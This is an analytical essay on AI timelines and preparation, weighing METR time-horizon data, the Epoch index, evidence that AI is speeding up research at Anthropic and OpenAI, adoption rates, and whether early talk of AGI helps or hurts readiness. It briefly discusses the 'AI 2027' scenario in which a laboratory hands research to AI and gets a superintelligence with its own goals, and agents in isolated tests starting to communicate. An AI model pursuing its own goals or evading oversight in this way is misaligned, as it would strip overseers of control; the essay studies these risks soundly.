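Past forecasting errors give some reason to take the early dates seriously. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. It found that superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also expected too little, and company leaders slightly too much. But 18 months is a short record, and forecasters who underestimated progress on test scores may still expect people to hand over authority sooner than they will.

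*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that different phrasings of the same definition can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years. The 12-year gap between three and 15 years in the model falls within that range.

### How much warning?

The early arrival of powerful AI matters less if people get a long warning, but the warning starts only when most decision-makers are convinced that it is coming. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) argues that AI improved dramatically in 2025 in ways that most users never noticed. Much of the progress was in agents that write software, which few journalists or policymakers use. Chatbots already answered simple questions well enough, so people who asked only those saw little change.

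Specialists can be surprised too. When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive forecast. They published new dates five days after METR's report, so good evidence can also change minds quickly, at least among people who already study the subject.

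METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, and convincing a sceptical minister may take longer. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic then removed from the public version most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to the speed-up, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment about it. Rodriguez also points out that when each model helps to build the next one sooner, people have less time to check it first. If progress speeds up in this way, powerful AI will arrive sooner and with less warning.

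Officials might get more warning if they agreed in advance on what evidence would convince them. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it has automated more than half of AI research. If such a trigger gave two years' warning instead of one, people who waited would reach 50% readiness instead of 25%. Officials would have to discuss powerful AI early to agree on the trigger, but this would take much less discussion than a public campaign.

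### How fast do institutions move?

The pace of adoption affects several parts of the model. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The researchers' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years later. If the critical moment comes only after ministries use AI in their daily work, slow adoption postpones it and also limits the harm from premature deployment.

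But a ministry that takes ten years to install new software will probably be slow to install safeguards too, so L grows along with T. Lead times have ranged from under two years for the American nuclear pledge to more than 12 years for autonomous weapons, where there is still no binding result. Slow adoption elsewhere also would not delay the moment when a laboratory hands its research to AI, because the laboratory doesn't have to wait for any ministry.

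The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2026) states that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Hype could therefore do far more harm in one country than in another, even if both face the same critical moment in an American laboratory.

Companies can reduce the need for early talk by making safeguards quicker to install. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they can put in place if AI arrives sooner than expected. If safeguards took one year to install instead of four, one year's warning would be enough in every row of the first table. But engineers would still have to develop and test those safeguards beforehand.

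### Does talk change the pace?

Early talk reduces preparation time if it brings the critical moment forward by more than the time left before the evidence would arrive. That limit is T − W, where T is the time until the critical moment without early talk and W is the warning the evidence would give. With three years left and one year's warning, the limit is two years. With 14 months left and the same warning, it is two months.

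Warnings about AI helped create OpenAI, which may have brought powerful AI forward by a few years. One more speech would probably speed up AI much less now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

The effect also depends on what people disclose. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's cuts to METR's report by saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up in AI development could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that the details were also commercially sensitive. His argument applies to technical details but not to general warnings about losing control, which don't show engineers how to go faster.

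Talk can also delay AI, which makes *a* negative. If Amodei's call to slow down had pushed a critical moment from 14 months away to 20, people who started preparing at once would reach 42.5% readiness, compared with 25% if they waited. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive rejected it. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up doesn't show that the call failed, because it mostly covers the period before Amodei's essay.

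A regulator who prepares quietly may avoid the problem. If her work doesn't speed up AI, she has the full 14 months and reaches 30% readiness, slightly more than if she had waited. This is another reason to describe a model's abilities instead of announcing superintelligence.

### Why neither date settles it

If powerful AI is very near, the value of raising the alarm at once depends on how much warning is coming. People who expect it very soon often conclude that they should, but with 14 months left and one year's warning, doing so can backfire. If no warning is coming, starting now gives 17.5% readiness and waiting gives 0%, so talking is better. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI is one to four years away, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late, and they take this as a reason for urgency. Urgent work can still succeed if it is simple. For example, it might take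 a week to write and teach an instruction to stop any test in which supposedly isolated agents start communicating.

A distant arrival date doesn't justify silence either, because some preparation takes far longer than four years. Ord recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", which Ord hadn't heard of. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so he thinks the risk of being too late reduces the expected value of writing one by only about a fifth.

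MacAskill and Moorhouse add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that much preparation has little downside if nobody ends up needing it. That is true of a training course for inspectors, but less true of a publicity campaign that persuades ministries to buy AI they can't supervise.

Careless predictions also do more harm if timelines are long. Ord expects some people to dismiss those who warned about AI if 2027 passes without a transformation, even though "AI 2027" presented that year as an illustration. Suppose officials would have had five years' warning, but years of failed predictions make them ignore the first three. Waiting to prepare then leaves them 50% ready instead of 100%, so the early talk has made early preparation necessary when it wasn't before.

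### What the model leaves out

In the model, all talk has the same effect, whether it is a careful forecast with a wide range of dates or a newspaper advertisement about winning an AI war. In reality, the forecast might mainly speed up preparation, while the advertisement might mainly speed up AI. A government that supported only talk like the forecast could increase preparation with less harm.

The model also has only one critical moment. A laboratory may hand over its research to AI in 2027, and an army may face a choice about nuclear warning systems ten years later. Each moment has its own lead time and warning time, and talk that prepares the army might hurry the laboratory. The officer with 600 targets to approve loses control gradually rather than at a critical moment, so in the model her case counts only as harm from premature deployment.

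The most generous assumption is that talk leads to preparation. With three years left, early talk prevents 37.5 units of harm if people act on it. If they don't, they start only when the evidence arrives, and the 15 units of harm from early deployment have bought nothing. The talk is then worthwhile only if the chance that people act on it is above

15 / 37.5 = 40%.

The nuclear pledge and the talks on autonomous weapons turned out so differently that they don't show whether the real chance is higher.

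## What do the measurements say about how fast AI is moving?

The time left to prepare depends on how soon AI gains decisive abilities, how suddenly it gains them and how quickly people put it to use. By December 2026 researchers had some evidence on each. AI was improving very quickly on tasks that a computer can grade. It was much less reliable at the messier work inside AI companies, and most ordinary firms were still adopting it slowly.

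### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure comes from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI agent, and estimates how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks would have a 50% time horizon of four hours, even if it finished each task in minutes.

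The first three values below are revised estimates that METR (2026) published in January. A later correction cut METR's values for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
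| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later readings put it at about four months. Going from 16 hours to 160, roughly a working month, takes 3.3 doublings. Counting from March 2026, the horizon would reach 160 hours in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days, in April 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in February 2028 if it doubled every seven.

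One forecaster's guesses show how hard the pace of AI progress is to predict, even for people who follow it closely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026, somewhat above the long-run trend. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that in February.

METR calls time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, METR has to guess its horizon, which is the task length at which its success would fall to half. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 in its January set and estimated the rest.

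The original tasks all involved software or research, and AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people share the chart anyway as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge work.

In November 2026, METR tried to address some of these problems by publishing tests that included longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, of "AI as Normal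 Technology", welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

### Combining many tests into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests so that researchers can compare models that took different ones. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, gave GPT-4 a score of 125.8, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. The best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since then it has climbed fairly steadily, by 14 or 15 points a year.

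Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes a rule of thumb that connects this index to METR's chart: five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five. At 14 points a year, that gives

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months.

This agrees well with the four-month estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because both measures depend on tests that companies try hard to do well on. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning. Epoch cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

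In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) raises the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which one point always means the same amount of extra ability, as one degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature. Without one, "AI is improving exponentially" and "AI is hitting a wall" are both shaky claims. He is right about ability in general, but a test of one particular ability, such as breaking into a well-protected browser, avoids much of the problem.

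### Why real work looks different

In 2026 OpenAI and Google published figures on how their own staff use AI. Naam calculates from these that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on four-hour tasks in METR's tests.

Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times faster. The rest probably reflects vague instructions, broken tools and work that no computer can grade. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and tool errors, but the gap remained large.

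The choice of an 80% standard also makes the gap look bigger. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that is hopeless at a quarter of its jobs, however short, can never reach 80% overall. At a 50% standard, OpenAI's agents look much better:

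| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. This suggests the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam argues that the 80% horizon on real work has grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted, and that the gap keeps widening. Both can be true if agents are improving quickly at the work they can already partly do and slowly at the rest. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents different tasks as the models improved.

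If AI's performance on real work lags its performance on tests by a factor of 100 but improves at the same rate, it needs about seven doublings to reach today's test level. That would take a little over two years if each doubling takes four months. On Naam's account, it would take much longer.

A model can score higher but be less useful. In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest leading model in early December 2026, more intelligent but a step backwards in many practical ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things.

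### How suddenly have hard tests fallen?

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But the corrections probably don't explain most of the rise.

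Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7%, less than six months after the best model had scored 0.5%. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% when run with different software, including features designed by OpenAI that manage what information stays in the model's context. The two scores give very different impressions of how much difficulty remained.

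A test score can rise suddenly without a sudden rise in ability. If a test has 100 questions of about equal difficulty, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all, raising its score from 5 to 95. After that, the test can register little further progress, however much the model improves.

Thresholds based on what a model can do in practice are more informative about warning time. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the "High" level for cyberattack in February 2026, and placed Astra at "Critical" on 1 September. A government that started preparing after the February decision had about seven months before the next level. Even the faster of the two American nuclear rules took 21 months. But OpenAI chose "High" as a precaution because it couldn't rule the ability out, so the actual time between the two levels of ability may have been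 shorter.

Tests can also miss an ability that turns out to matter. In early December 2026 the US government and eight companies, including Apple, Google and Cloudflare, urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. thezvi linked the urgency to recent advances by AI and expected more such surprises, though he was still waiting for clearer facts. Replacing the world's encryption takes years, so even a clear warning may not leave enough time.

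AI companies see their models' new abilities before anyone else. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research, though their catastrophic risk was still low. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. At the recent pace, the time horizon would have nearly doubled by then.

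### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection is weakly supported because it relies on six months of data from one company.

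A model can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up progress much. In September Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling of its pace, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the 11-week study that led forecasters to bring their dates forward, then found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. According to the details thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the finding covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

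METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this share very uncertain.

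Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people had answered casual polls on Slack. The two figures can also both be right. Suppose a project takes 12 months, six of writing code and six of waiting for training runs. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster and does nothing for the waiting, the project takes

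6 / 12 + 6 = 6.5 months,

which is only 1.8 times as fast. Further gains in coding would then make little difference until AI also reduced the number of training runs or chose better ones.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. A Russian account of OpenAI's findings, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), puts the rate at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% faster than Epoch's, compared with a 90% increase at Anthropic.

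In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. But researchers at the company credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all of them. One researcher who worked on the initial training still thought he had better judgment than AI about which ideas were worth pursuing, but he doubted that this would last.

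The difference between the companies has several possible explanations. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which is easier than moving the frontier. METR acknowledged that progress during its baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. It also counted models that Anthropic had not released. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR, because money also buys data, staff and computing for experiments.

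Outsiders can't settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. AI is probably speeding up research at both companies, and an overall doubling at Anthropic is plausible. Whether this speed-up leads to further speed-ups is much less certain. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

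### How closely have events followed "AI 2027"?

The scenario has been more accurate about the behaviour of companies and governments than many readers expected in April 2025. In it, the Pentagon signs large contracts with the leading laboratories in late 2026. The Pentagon actually signed contracts worth $800 million in mid-2025, as the AI Futures Project later pointed out. thezvi judges that METR's doubling came several months earlier than in the scenario.

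Its forecasts of what AI can do alone have held up less well. Naam reproduces a chart from the original forecast in which AI can complete, by late 2026, tasks that take people months and, by the end of 2027, tasks that take them more than a year. He puts these task lengths at over 100 times what agents manage on real work at 80% reliability. The chart used METR's kind of task, and its makers had said that real work might well be harder, so the gap is a bigger problem for readers who took the chart literally than for its makers.

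After METR's report, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Events have not yet tested the part of the scenario that matters most for human control, in which a laboratory hands its research over to AI and ends up with a superintelligence that has its own goals.

Gradual progress so far isn't evidence against the scenario either. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research step by step, and the AI Futures Project agrees. The project's curve has no sudden jump but becomes extremely steep.

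### Forecasts of different things

Published dates for powerful AI range from next year to never, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has one question on "weakly general AI", which mostly involves passing tests of language and mathematics and playing a video game. Another, on the "first general AI system", also requires the AI to assemble a model car. Lindsay has in mind a single system that exceeds people in every area of thought.

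| Forecast | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | probably 2027, unless companies slow down | an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | weakly general AI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | first general AI system |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) | AI better than top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation |
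| Lindsay, November 2025 | close to zero chance by 2041 | one system better than people in all areas of thought |

The institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The experts' chance that it arrives by 2050 is therefore roughly half of 80%, or 40%. The institute thinks recent test results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The first three rows may be compatible with the fourth, since a laboratory could automate its research long before AI matched the best lawyers, teachers and diplomats.

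Lindsay argues that AI cannot make the moral and institutional commitments on which judgment depends, borrowing the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn". His argument doesn't rely on progress slowing. If he is right, AI won't take over setting goals in war or politics. But writing code and running experiments may not need much of that commitment, so his argument offers little reassurance about a laboratory that stops checking its models' research.

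Doubts about current methods are more common than doubts as strong as his. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) cites a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before most of the progress described above, and they were judging one route to AGI rather than predicting when it would arrive.

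### How fast are people adopting AI?

Adoption looks slow by comparison. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) draws on a regular US Census survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. The time horizon would have doubled twice over a period similar to the survey's eight months.

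Large companies move faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Many firms seem to be installing agents before learning how to benefit from them.

Counting users can also exaggerate how much AI matters in daily work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. People in government may therefore consult AI often well before their ministry officially adopts it.

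AI adoption inside the laboratories is extremely fast. At OpenAI, the work that agents did for each researcher per day rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits the Census figures, while the AI Futures Project's account fits what is happening at OpenAI. If both patterns continue, officials will have seen few small failures of AI agents by the time a laboratory reaches a critical moment.

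### What should change each side's mind?

People who expect powerful AI soon would have predicted the models' rapid gains on hard tests, the quick move from High to Critical and some acceleration of AI research. It is harder for them to explain the gap between the models' performance on tests and in real work, the small speed-up at OpenAI and the models' failure to design a single useful evaluation. They should expect powerful AI to arrive later than they now think if people still supply most of the research ideas at every leading laboratory at the end of 2027, or if OpenAI's success rate on tasks of four to eight hours is still below 50% at the end of 2028.

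Sceptics would have predicted slow adoption, flat profits and weak judgment. Fast progress in mathematics and cyberattack has contradicted many of them, as has METR's finding, if it holds up. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's real work is a good test of Naam's position. Growth from 16 minutes to a full eight-hour day would take nearly five doublings. If that happened within two years, or one doubling every five months, the pace on real work would be close to the pace on tests, and he should accept that the charts had been early rather than wrong. He should also reconsider if a second company had a doubling like Anthropic's, confirmed by outsiders who could publish their evidence.

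If talk of AGI rushes AI into decisions, as critics of hype argue, a period with record amounts of such talk should have brought faster adoption by firms than four percentage points in eight months. Critics can reply that the rush is in armies, police forces and visa offices, which a survey of firms doesn't cover. Counting the decisions that public agencies hand to AI each year, and how many of them a person overturns, would test this directly. If agencies continued to hand over few decisions, or people kept overturning the AI's mistakes, critics should worry less about deployment. If the number handed over grew quickly while the number overturned fell towards zero, people who urge preparation would have to accept that humans were already losing control of ordinary decisions.
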